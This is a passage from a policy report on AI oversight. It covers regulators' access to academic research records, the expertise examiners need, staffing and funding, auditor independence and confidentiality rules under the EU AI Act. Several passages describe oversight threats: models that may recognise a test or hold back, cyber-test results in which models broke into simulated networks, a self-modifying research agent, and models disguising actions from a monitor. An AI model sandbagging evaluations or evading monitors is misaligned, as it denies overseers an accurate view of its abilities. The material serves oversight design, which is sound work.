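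Export offices would nevertheless be a useful point of contact for an AI regulator, since their staff already ask researchers what they are building and who is paying. Some funders require screening when researchers apply for a grant, and the European Commission recommends further checks during and at the end of projects that raise concerns. But these offices look for knowledge leaving the country, so they could miss a group that ran a dangerous agent for a year without exporting anything.

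### China's ethics reviews

China has gone further than any of these systems by requiring universities and companies to submit certain AI research for review before it begins. A general regulation on science ethics has applied since December 2023. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it as *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). In early April 2026, ten government bodies issued more detailed measures for AI, which took effect immediately on a trial basis.

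China's AI measures cover research and development that may pose ethical risks to dignity, public order, health, the environment or sustainable development. Under the procedure translated in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), the project leader applies to the institution's own ethics committee with a file that gives the project's aims, staff, funding, algorithms, data sources, test methods and expected uses. The file must also contain a risk assessment and an emergency plan. It is almost a work programme for the project, and no regulator in Europe or the United States routinely gets anything like it from universities.

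The committee normally decides within 30 days. It can approve the project, require changes or reject it, and it usually checks an approved project at least once a year. An institution without a suitable committee can pay an outside service centre to do the review. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) notes that a draft had required committees only "where conditions permit", a phrase the final version dropped.

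Three kinds of AI project need a second review by experts whom a ministry or province appoints:

- systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can sway public opinion or mobilise people
- highly autonomous decision systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health

Under the 2023 rules, the panel has at least five experts, and two-thirds of them must approve. None may belong to the committee that did the first review. The panel normally reports within another 30 days. Once the project has final approval, the institution has 30 days to register the plan and the review results on a national platform. The institution then reports on progress by 31 March each year, and the committee checks the project about every six months.

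The government therefore holds a central record of the listed projects, while files on the rest stay with the committees. The list reflects the state's priorities. It includes influence on public opinion but not cyberattacks or the design of pathogens, and a self-improving model would be covered only if officials read the third category broadly. A project may also not need the second review if it already needs approval or registration under generative AI rules that include ethical requirements.

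The committee belongs to the institution that wants the project to go ahead, so it has a reason to be lenient. Its members may also lack the knowledge to judge the project. Liu Junrong, an ethicist at Guangzhou Medical University, writes in an August 2026 article on AI and medical ethics that review committees vary widely in ability, and recommends hiring independent advisers where members do not know the field. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026) reports that the AI measures set no penalties of their own and rely on those in other laws.

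It is too early to judge the results. In May, the industry ministry began a pilot programme for AI ethics review in provinces with national AI innovation zones (Xinhua, *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services*, 2026). By late August it was organising ethics reviews in several cities (姜, *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查*, 2026). A state research institute was still preparing to open a service centre that month (MLex, *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands*, 2026).

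### Stanford's experiment

Stanford University has tried a gentler kind of review, the Ethics and Society Review, which began in 2020 with an AI grant programme. Applicants wrote a short statement of the risks their project posed to society and how they would reduce them. A panel of academics from several disciplines read the statements and discussed the difficult ones with the researchers. The university released the money only after the researchers completed this process.

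In a 2021 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues evaluated the first year, which covered 41 proposals. All 26 researchers who answered the relevant questions were willing to submit future projects for review, and 15 felt that the review had influenced their project's design. The panel's most common concerns were harm to minority groups, the involvement of affected people, misuse and unrepresentative data.

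The results show that researchers will accept a review of possible harm to society and that many think it affects their work, but not that it prevented any harm. The evidence is self-reported and has no comparison group. Only 26 researchers answered, so the true share who felt influenced could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%. The review covered only people seeking funding from that programme.

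The statements are short and researchers write them early, so a regulator could collect and read them all with little effort. But Stanford's panel worked as an adviser, and applicants who expected officials to read their statements might admit fewer risks. Officials would do better to ask a university for a list of projects in which its panel had found a serious risk of misuse, and then request the file on one or two of them.

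### Does academic freedom rule out access?

Opponents of access to university records can base an argument on legal protections for academic freedom. Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights states that scientific research "shall be free of constraint". Article 5(3) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, declares research and teaching free. The US Constitution does not mention academic freedom, but the Supreme Court has treated it as a special concern of the First Amendment.

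Some argue that academic freedom protects all of research, including the choice of question and method, and not just the finished paper. This is settled law in Germany, where the Federal Constitutional Court held it in 1973. American law is less clear because many of the leading cases concern teaching or professors' political loyalties.

They then argue that officials who can read unfinished work influence it even if they never forbid anything. There are grounds for this worry. In 2010 Virginia's attorney general, a critic of climate science, demanded years of emails and grant records concerning the climate scientist Michael Mann from the University of Virginia. The state's supreme court stopped him in 2012, but only because the fraud law did not cover the university. China's reviews raise a similar concern. According to CSET's summary of an earlier draft, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial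 Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, committees were to confirm that AI did not undermine "the Communist Party-led social order".

American courts have weighed the possible harm to academic freedom differently depending on the records requested. In 1982 a federal appeals court refused to order researchers at the University of Wisconsin to hand over notes from unfinished studies of dioxin, a toxic chemical, partly because of the burden on their academic freedom. In 1990 the Supreme Court ordered the University of Pennsylvania to give the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission its confidential assessments of a professor, and found the claimed harm to academic freedom speculative. A regulator would therefore do better to ask for administrative records, such as risk assessments or computing logs, than for scientists' notes.

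European law does not support the argument's further premise that no public interest is strong enough to justify the intrusion. The Charter allows proportionate limits that have a basis in law and leave the core of the right intact. Germany's Basic Law sets no express limits on freedom of research, but the courts accept limits that protect other constitutional values, such as life and health. In 2010 the Constitutional Court upheld a public register of sites where people grow genetically modified plants, including for research, although the challengers feared that vandals would use it. Héau reports that some national authorities have made clear that academic freedom does not exempt anyone from export controls.

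Academics publish the work from most projects anyway, which gives officials good reason to leave those projects' files alone. Officials do need the files of the few projects that could cause harm before anyone writes a paper, and of work that a sponsor can keep secret. Academic freedom therefore justifies strict limits on access, but not a ban.

### Reading a file is not granting permission

Academic freedom is a much stronger objection to a rule that requires permission than to one that gives regulators access to records. Access to a university's risk assessment, like access to a company's research plan, stops nobody from publishing. In the United States, according to Mark and Scher, the government could classify AI research as secret only if it showed that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They cite Daniel Bernstein, who in the 1990s challenged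 the requirement that he get a licence to publish an encryption program he had written as an academic project. A district court agreed that the requirement restrained his speech, although the case never reached the Supreme Court.

Rules that give regulators access to information can accidentally require researchers to get permission for their work. Under the British biological rules, if the authorities ask for more information about a notification, the laboratory may not start the work until they approve it in writing. If it has already started, it must stop, apart from storing or destroying the organisms. That is sensible for a dangerous virus, but in an AI law it would let an official halt any project by asking a question about it. The law should state that research may continue while the university answers, unless the regulator separately shows a serious and immediate danger.

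The regulator should not have routine access to the records of most academic AI research. Universities should assess and record the risks of a small group of projects, notify the regulator of them, and show it the records on request.

### A theory paper

Suppose two mathematicians prove that a new training method needs only a tenth of the usual compute. The proof could matter more than most experiments, because a company could then use 10^24 operations, below the EU's threshold, to train a model as capable as one that would usually take 10^25. A regulator would find no computing cluster to inspect and no AI agent to contain. The mathematicians' grant application describes a problem they had not yet solved, and the proof will be online within weeks.

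Officials should have no access to university researchers' files, and requiring researchers to seek permission would be useless and probably unlawful in the United States. The nuclear rules on declaring research similarly leave out theoretical work. The regulator's best response is to employ someone who can read a paper and understand what it means for the threshold.

### A self-improving prototype

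Suppose four doctoral students give an AI agent 64 chips on their university's cluster for 90 days. The agent starts from a model that anyone can download. It rewrites its own training code, trains a new version of itself, and keeps the change if the new version is better. At the speed assumed earlier, the project uses about 2 × 10^23 operations, a fiftieth of the EU's threshold.

Officials would learn little from the existing records. The project has no volunteers, so there may be no ethics file. The computing allocation gives the number of chips and a title, and the grant application, written two years earlier, may not mention agents. In China, the students would have to apply to a committee if the project posed an ethical risk, but the project might not need the second review or appear on the national platform.

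A short risk assessment would be much more useful. It would state whether the agent can reach the internet or start jobs beyond its quota, how often a person checks its changes, and who can shut it down at night. The university would notify the regulator, and the students could start once they had an acknowledgement, as for a repeat class 2 project in British biology.

It is difficult to define which projects need a notice. Software that automatically searches for better training settings is routine, and a rule that covered all of it would overwhelm the regulator with notices about student coursework. The duty could apply only when an agent changes its own training and can act outside a sealed environment. Students could then avoid the paperwork by disconnecting the agent from the internet, which would also make the experiment safer. Some students would fail to send a required notice, through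 ignorance or haste, so the university should compare its notices with the cluster's logs.

### A laboratory run jointly with a frontier developer

In the last case, a university and a frontier developer share a laboratory. The company supplies 2,000 chips and an unreleased model, pays half the salaries and may delay any paper by six months. The professor in charge also works for the company two days a week.

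The contract is the most revealing record here because it would show who owns the results, which internal model the laboratory uses and what the company may keep secret. Under the European Commission's export control indicators, the funding and the company's review of papers both suggest that this is not basic research. In the United States, the laboratory could lose the fundamental research exception if the company could block publication altogether.

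Without a clear rule, each partner could refer officials to the other. The company could say that the project is academic, and the university could reply that the contract and the model are the company's trade secrets. New York's exemption for academic research might encourage a developer to move sensitive work to a campus. A company that planned to use the results in its products would have difficulty claiming the AI Act's exemption for purely scientific work, but the AI Office could still request information only from the company.

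A law should treat work on the developer's unreleased model as the developer's own research, wherever it takes place. The company would have the same duties for this work as for work in its own offices, and the university would have to keep the contract, the access logs and the risk assessment available. A doctoral student in the same building who works only with public models and university money should keep the ordinary academic protection. If the student later gets an account on the company's system, the access log will show when the student's status changed.

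## The scientific expertise a regulator needs

Officials who obtain a research plan or a test report need scientific expertise to understand it. A lawyer without special training can follow an email about a price-fixing meeting, but could do little with a line in a developer's work programme that reads "RL on terminal tasks, 4,000 chips, 3 weeks, sandbox v2". Someone who has trained models would know that the company plans to reward a model for completing jobs at a computer's command line, and that this may also make the model better at breaking into computers. They would ask first about the sandbox, the sealed environment in which the model works, and then about the chips.

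### What examiners have to be able to do

Reading a work programme is one of five tasks a regulator needs scientists for. It suits people who have planned training runs, because much of the job is noticing what a plan leaves out, such as time for testing between the end of training and the first internal use.

Examiners must also judge whether an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, supports the developer's conclusion. They need to know statistics and have practical experience of elicitation, the skill of getting a model to perform at its best. If testers do this poorly, a model may fail a test that it is able to pass.

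Running an independent test is a much bigger job because it takes engineers, secure computers and specialists in the danger being tested, such as network defenders for a hacking test or virologists for a test about pathogens. No regulator could repeat every test that developers run, so it should save its own tests for important claims that rest on weak evidence.

Forecasting what a planned run may produce is the least developed of these skills. Developers can predict one quantity well: the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. It tends to fall as training compute C rises, along a curve of the form

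L(C) = L₀ + a × C^(−b)

Here L₀ is a floor, and developers estimate a and b from smaller models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predicting the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. If b is 0.05, ten times as much compute cuts the part of the loss above the floor by about 11%. Nobody can tell from that figure whether the model could design a pathogen. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's results on some programming problems, but found other abilities harder to foresee. An examiner therefore has to extrapolate from earlier models' results on particular dangerous tasks, and should give a range instead of a single answer.

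The last task is knowing what to ask next. The inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant had seen warning signs of the corrosion but did not follow them up. People learn what to ask mainly by handling cases, so even an excellent researcher who joins a regulator from a laboratory will need time to learn it.

### Checking a claim that a model is not dangerous

Suppose the company in the earlier examples finishes its run of 4.8 × 10^25 operations and reports that the new model cannot break into a well-defended company network without human help. Its evidence is 20 attempts on a simulated network, all of them failures. A competent examiner would ask at least the following questions:

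| Question | Why it matters | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly did the test measure? | A model that fails on one network may succeed on another | Network security |
| Which version of the model did the company test? | Filters, or an early checkpoint, could hide the ability | Knowledge of how developers train and release models |
| What tools, time and instructions did the model have? | It might have succeeded with a better set-up | Elicitation and software engineering |
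| Has any person or model ever passed this test? | The test may be impossible or broken | Experience of building tests |
| Which attempts did the company leave out, and why? | Exclusions can change the result | Statistics |
| Did the model recognise the test or hold back? | The failures may not reflect its real ability | Reading chains of thought, retraining models |
| What result would have changed the company's conclusion? | A standard chosen afterwards can fit any result | Experimental design |
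| When will the finding be out of date? | Further training or new tools could add the ability | Forecasting |

The statistics alone weaken the company's claim. After 20 independent failures, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. A model that succeeds once in 20 tries would pass the company's test 36% of the time, and an attacker who ran it 50 times would have a 92% chance of getting in at least once. If the records show that six of the attempts ended because the simulated network crashed, only 14 count, and the upper limit rises to 19%.

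The examiner would also want a positive control, which checks that a test can detect an ability when it is present. The company could use the same set-up to test another model already known to have the ability. If that model fails too, the 20 failures are not evidence that the first model lacks the ability.

Few people have all the skills in the table. A team of four might cover them: a machine-learning engineer, a statistician, a network defender and someone who has worked on model training at a developer. For a claim about pathogens, a biologist would replace the network defender. The team should first ask for the full records of the 20 attempts, the time limits and any excluded runs. The company already has these, so providing them takes little work, and after reading them the regulator may not need to run its own test.

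### What in-house testers can produce

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has staff who can build such tests as well as check them. In December 2026 it published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network and its hardest test of hacking ability so far. Its earlier networks contained a weak path planted for models to find, but Zero Energy had none. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI took five months to design, build and secure the network. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the government's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

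OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of model use, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this before in its test networks.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so its success rate on this network is very probably above 78%. The details of a test, such as its time limit, matter a lot. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, at least six of GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes would have counted as failures. An examiner would also ask how many of that model's runs did not finish, and why.

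AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the testers disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe what customers can do with them. But testing without safeguards is the right way to decide how well a developer must protect a model's weights, because a thief could remove the safeguards. Nobody was defending the network during the tests, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, so a company with an alert security team might fare better.

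Sol's failures also show how little a negative result can prove. Sol never passed the hardest available test, but it was one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, though it may not have managed that alone. A regulator that relied on a developer's truthful report of those failures would have underestimated what could go wrong.

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before OpenAI launched it. It could do this only because the network was ready. A regulator that started building such a test when it first heard of the model would have finished months after the release. This is another reason for advance notice, since examiners need to know which abilities to prepare for.

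### Staff, money and computing power

The AI Office has legal powers that AISI lacks, but far fewer testers. Published counts of its staff differ, partly because they cover different groups. Pisonero Hernández reported that, before the Office's enforcement powers took effect, the Commission put its total staff at more than 140, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of whom had technical backgrounds. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 people in the unit in late July. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people across the safety and compliance units, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reports 38 additional staff. These are probably the posts Politis describes, in which case few of the new recruits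 were at work when enforcement began.

If the Commission fills all the new posts, the two units will have about 110 people by the end of 2027. According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In December 2024, Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, called for at least 200 in the safety and compliance units.

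Neither target comes with an estimate of the work involved. As a rough calculation, if a test on the scale of Zero Energy takes six people five months, it uses 30 person-months. A unit of 36 people has 432 person-months a year, so testing one network for one kind of danger would take about 7% of its time. The unit also has to read safety frameworks, follow up incidents and answer companies' lawyers.

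Pay is one reason for the shortage. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from autumn 2025, found the Office advertising lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at the leading companies can easily earn more than a million dollars. Hiring also takes months, so some candidates accept other jobs before the Commission decides. Recruits must be EU citizens, and there is political pressure to balance nationalities. Applications to be the Office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission did not announce the appointment until summer 2026. It chose Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist whom it describes as known for work on the safety, verification and control of AI systems.

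The Office has nevertheless attracted some strong people, including researchers from Oxford, Google and AISI. Some scientists will accept lower pay for work they find interesting or important. A regulator can probably recruit its first 20 specialists this way more easily than its next hundred.

AISI is better placed. It reports having more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million. Most of AISI's job offers pay between £65,000 and £145,000, with the top of that range well above the AI Office's, and it can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical posts. It also has priority access to public computing facilities in which Britain is investing more than £1.5 billion.

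The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has much less money. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that the center has about $15 million for the 2026 financial year, including part of a loan, and that even a minimal version would need $26 million a year. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) sets out a plan to raise the center's funding from $11 million to $28 million in 2027. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who has proposed establishing the center in law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

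These budgets are small compared with the cost of training. Renting chips for the run in the earlier example would cost about $67 million, more than four times the American center's annual budget. But a regulator does not need to train frontier models. Twelve runs at $168 each cost about $2,000. Even retraining the example company's model with 1% of its original compute, to look for hidden abilities, would cost around $670,000 for chips. Most of the money has to go to people who can design the tests and interpret the results.

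National authorities in the EU need a different kind of expertise because they supervise AI products such as recruitment software, not frontier models. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* describes how European and national authorities divide supervision. Article 70 of the AI Act requires each national authority to have enough permanent staff with an "in-depth understanding" of AI, data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and product safety. A small country will struggle to recruit all of this expertise for one office. It can ask the EU's scientific panel for help, though it may have to pay a fee.

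### Hiring, borrowing and buying expertise

Permanent staff remember earlier cases and are paid only by the regulator. They can compare a company's latest plan with last year's and notice that a promised test is missing. But their technical knowledge goes out of date quickly, because the newest methods are unpublished and known only inside the companies. An engineer who left a developer two years ago would recognise the outline of a training plan but might misjudge the details. Regulators can slow this decline by giving examiners time for their own research, as AISI does.

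Secondment brings in specialists with current knowledge for a year or two. A university or another public body lends the specialist, usually continues to pay the salary, and gets back someone who understands regulation. A developer could also lend engineers, and they would know the most. But an engineer who will return to the company cannot credibly examine it, and should not see a rival's research plans. Secondments from universities avoid most of this conflict, although the regulator still loses each specialist soon after they learn the job.

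An expert panel gives a regulator a wide range of expertise at low cost. The AI Act's scientific panel has 60 members, who must be independent of AI providers and publicly declare their interests. One member might understand pathogens and another the inner workings of neural networks, and the AI Office could not employ a full-time specialist in every such field. But the members have other jobs, and a panel that meets occasionally cannot follow a training run from week to week. It is most useful for reviewing conclusions that the Office's own examiners have reached.

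Contracted evaluators can supply a finished test. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of work to help it evaluate models, with separate contracts for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Contracts let a regulator expand quickly for one project and end the arrangement if the work is poor. But Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. Some experienced ones, such as METR and Apollo Research, already assess OpenAI or Anthropic under agreements with those companies. The Office might have to exclude them if it interpreted the independence rule strictly, but a loose interpretation might let it send an evaluator to check a company that the evaluator relies on for access to unreleased models.

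A regulator needs some experts of its own, whichever outsiders it uses, to write the contract and judge the results. Without them, it cannot tell a careful report from a superficial one.

### AI as an examiner's assistant

Anthropic's review of its break-ins covered roughly 141,000 test runs. At ten minutes each, reading them all would take 23,500 hours, or a year's work for about 13 people. Suppose a program reads them first and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless runs. Officials would then have about 1,400 to read, which would take one person six or seven weeks. But if the program has a 95% chance of catching each real break-in, it has about a one in seven chance of missing at least one of three break-ins. Examiners should also read a random sample of the runs that the program did not flag.

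The best AI tools come from the companies under examination. An official who used OpenAI's model to analyse Anthropic's research plans would be sending Anthropic's secrets to a competitor. If the official used Anthropic's own model instead, they would have to trust that it didn't tend to overlook Anthropic's mistakes.

A regulator could run an open model on its own machines to avoid sending the documents anywhere. The model's abilities would be a little out of date. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. An open model would be good enough for sorting transcripts, but may not be able to detect that a more capable model has disguised what it was doing.

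### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a more radical answer in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set target outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI developer would have to buy regulatory services from one of these firms, which would write the detailed rules, invent ways to check compliance and monitor its clients. Officials would supervise the firms and revoke the licence of any that missed the targets.

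The argument for private regulators is that they could match AI companies' pay and raise capital to develop better tests. Competition would also give them a reason to look for methods that cause developers less trouble, whereas a government agency has no rival that might take away its work. And one firm could hold licences in several countries, so developers would not face a different set of tests in each.

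Competition could also reward leniency, because the developer chooses which firm to hire. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking outcomes, which works for frequent, measurable harms, such as self-driving car crashes, but works badly for rare disasters. If a private regulator's methods left a 5% chance of a catastrophe every year, there would still be a 77% chance of five years without one, and officials would have no reason to revoke its licence. They would have to examine its methods instead, which requires the scientific expertise that the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

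Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, a private regulator might depend on one of them for a third of its income. The proposal for private regulators therefore looks better suited to the thousands of companies that build products on AI models than to the few that train the largest ones.

### When the company pays the examiner

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Large polluting factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, who also ran the inspection experiment described earlier, randomly moved 233 of 473 factories to a different system for two years and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

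Under the new system, the researchers and the regulator assigned auditors to factories at random, instead of letting the factories choose, and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians repeated a random 20% of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but repeat measurements found that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the reductions. Gujarat later adopted random assignment of auditors as policy.

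The experiment is strong evidence that auditors respond to who hires them and who checks their work. It does not show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced nearly all the changes together. The comparison with AI is also limited, because a technician can return to a chimney and measure the same gas against a legal limit, whereas two competent teams can disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Gujarat also had many auditors doing routine work, while only a few evaluators assess AI models. Some of them, such as METR, have a public reputation for independence that they would lose by favoring a developer.

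However, reputation did not fully protect American bond-rating agencies from the influence of whoever paid them. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged bond issuers, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, found that Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds. When Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to Moody's level.

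An AI regulator could copy the main features of the Gujarat reform. It would collect a fee from each frontier developer, choose the evaluator itself, and have a second team repeat a sample of the tests with the same access. The EU already charges the largest online platforms up to 0.05% of their worldwide annual net income to fund their supervision. With only four or five qualified evaluators, assigning them at random would matter less than taking the choice away from the developer.

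### Job offers, shares and free credits

Public examiners may hope to work for the companies they examine. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also more lenient towards other firms that might hire them. But *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found mostly the opposite at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, where lawyers who later moved to private firms had tended to pursue cases more aggressively.

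This may be because a trial lawyer impresses future employers by winning in public, while a patent examiner makes many technical judgments that few people review. AI examiners would be more like patent examiners. A regulator could make it harder for them to slant their judgments by having a second examiner review each important one and recording the reasons for it.

Bans on changing jobs are a less attractive remedy. EU officials must already tell their institution about any job they take within two years of leaving, and the institution can forbid it. A stricter rule would deter the engineers the AI Office most needs, because they may expect to return to industry. Hiring from industry is valuable, as when AISI recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung, who had worked at OpenAI. Such recruits should sell any shares in AI developers and, for a time, not work on cases involving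 their former employer.

Institutions can also become dependent on AI companies. AISI has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, and it tests models only with their developers' consent. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, a separate body, is to receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The credits cost the companies less than their face value, and nothing suggests that the companies have received favours in return. But a government that relies on such gifts risks losing them if it offends the companies, so a regulator should pay for the models it uses.

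Governments can also pressure their own scientists. In June 2026, Senator Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that the American center had received orders to stop publishing its test findings (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). The letter does not confirm these reports. A statute could protect the center by requiring it to publish its conclusions, with exceptions for dangerous details and trade secrets.

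### Can a public body keep pace?

Sceptics doubt that any of this will be enough. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a model completed one of the institute's simulated attacks on a company network for the first time. The institute then built harder networks, and the newest models solved the hardest the first time they were tested on it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". If one of the best-equipped public teams in the world misjudges the next model by that much, an office of 36 will do worse. An interviewee in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* thinks the gap between AI's abilities and governments' oversight "is still widening".

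A regulator has to be able to check particular claims about a developer's research, but it doesn't have to match that research. Developers spend tens of millions of dollars on a training run, while AISI established what two of the resulting models could do to a network for a few hundred dollars per test run, after five months' preparation. Many of the important claims can be checked without frontier science. An examiner with ordinary security training can find out whether a test environment has an open connection to the internet, or whether anyone reads the monitoring alerts at night. The British Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) promises support for more of this kind of checking through "AI verification", which tests whether companies' claims about how they developed and assessed their systems are true.

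The answer is much weaker for claims that a model cannot do something, because no number of failed attempts can prove them. Once models pass every test the examiners have, the results also no longer show how much more the models can do. More staff would help to build new tests faster, but they would not help much if AI were speeding up the developers' research and the examiners still needed five months for each test. Regulators will therefore probably have to use AI to build tests as well.

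Legislators can reduce the expertise a regulator needs by putting the burden of proof on the developer. The developer has the engineers, the internal versions of the model and the records, so it can design a test and show that the test would have detected the danger. The examiner then has to find the flaws in that argument, which is easier than constructing it. Sometimes neither side will be able to tell whether a model is dangerous. The examiner should then report that and list what the testers tried, rather than record the model as safe because nobody proved it dangerous.

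## Sharing confidential information with foreign regulators

Frontier developers offer the same models in many countries, so a danger officials discover in Brussels probably exists in London and Tokyo too. The officials may want to tell a peer authority, a body in another country with a similar supervisory role. But their evidence usually comes from a company's documents, and the law restricts what they may do with them.

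In 1973 Stanley Adams, a manager at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, secretly gave the European Commission evidence that the company was breaking competition law. Commission officials later handed the company copies of documents that helped it identify him as the source. The Swiss authorities arrested Adams for economic espionage, and his wife killed herself while he was in custody. In 1985 the Court of Justice held that the Commission had breached its duty of confidentiality and ordered it to pay half of his losses.

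Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids EU officials from revealing professional secrets, even after they leave their jobs. In the United States, a federal official who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year. Such rules also help authorities trust one another. The European Commission's *Recital 167* page, which reproduces the AI Act's explanation of its secrecy rules, gives their aim as "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities.

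A duty of secrecy applies even when a foreign official asks for the information. An information gateway is a legal provision that permits a regulator to share confidential information under set conditions. For example, the UK's Enterprise Act 2002 makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, for competition and consumer officials to disclose certain information about a business. One exception allows them to disclose it to authorities abroad after considering matters such as the seriousness of the case.

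### Four kinds of confidential information

A single test report can contain four kinds of sensitive information, each under different rules.

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A developer's training methods and work programme would normally qualify. Officials may use trade secrets in their own work, but they need the owner's consent or a gateway (a legal provision that permits disclosure) to send them to another authority.

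Personal data includes the names of the engineers who ran a test and any customer conversations in the logs. The EU allows transfers to countries whose data protection it considers adequate, and in December 2025 it renewed its decision that the UK qualifies. Its decision on the United States covers only companies that join a certification scheme, so officials would need another safeguard before sending personal data to an American agency. Deleting the names is usually simpler, since a foreign regulator seldom needs them to understand a danger.

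Security-sensitive findings are harder to deal with because no single law defines them. If a test shows that a model can disable a common type of industrial controller, the result may be neither a trade secret nor classified, but a criminal could still use the details. Charnock and colleagues warn that descriptions of a developer's defences could also help attackers, or even a misaligned model, to get round those defences. A foreign regulator needs the conclusion urgently but may never need the method, so officials should separate the two.

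Classified material is information that a government has formally marked as secret. According to the European Commission, the EU shares such material with other countries only case by case, and only where it has a security of information agreement with them. Its agreement with the UK has applied since 1 January 2021. Classifying a finding can therefore provide a way to share it with another government, but only officials with the right clearance can then read it, and the engineers who could fix the problem may not have that clearance.

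### Article 78, paragraph by paragraph

The EU AI Act's *Article 78* binds the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act. The article has applied since 2 August 2025, according to *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, a year before the Commission gained its power to fine model providers. The amendments of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, did not change Article 78.

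The first paragraph requires officials to protect trade secrets, including source code, as well as public and national security and the "effective implementation" of the Act, including inspections and investigations. It doesn't rank these interests, so a company can cite trade secrets to resist disclosure, and an official can cite effective implementation to justify it. According to an analysis on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), the article looks balanced but in practice favours secrecy over scrutiny. This is plausible for sharing abroad, because officials may be sued for wrongly disclosing a secret but usually face no consequences for withholding information.

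Under the second paragraph, authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and using their powers. They must protect the data with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. The AI Office therefore cannot keep company documents in case a foreign regulator later asks for them.

The stored material could be extremely valuable. The European Commission may ask for model weights, hosting infrastructure and employee-level access, among other things, under implementing rules it adopted in July 2026, although Article 92 of the Act does not mention weights. It can also make the provider switch off any logging of what the Commission's testers do. Outside experts must follow the same secrecy rules as officials, and the Commission has to check their information security before appointing them.

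The third paragraph covers information that national authorities exchange in confidence with each other or with the Commission. Whoever receives it must consult the authority it came from before disclosing it. The sentence that sets out this duty is badly drafted, and a lawyer could read it as covering only high-risk systems that police, border or asylum authorities use. On either reading, the recipient only has to consult the source authority, which cannot veto the disclosure.

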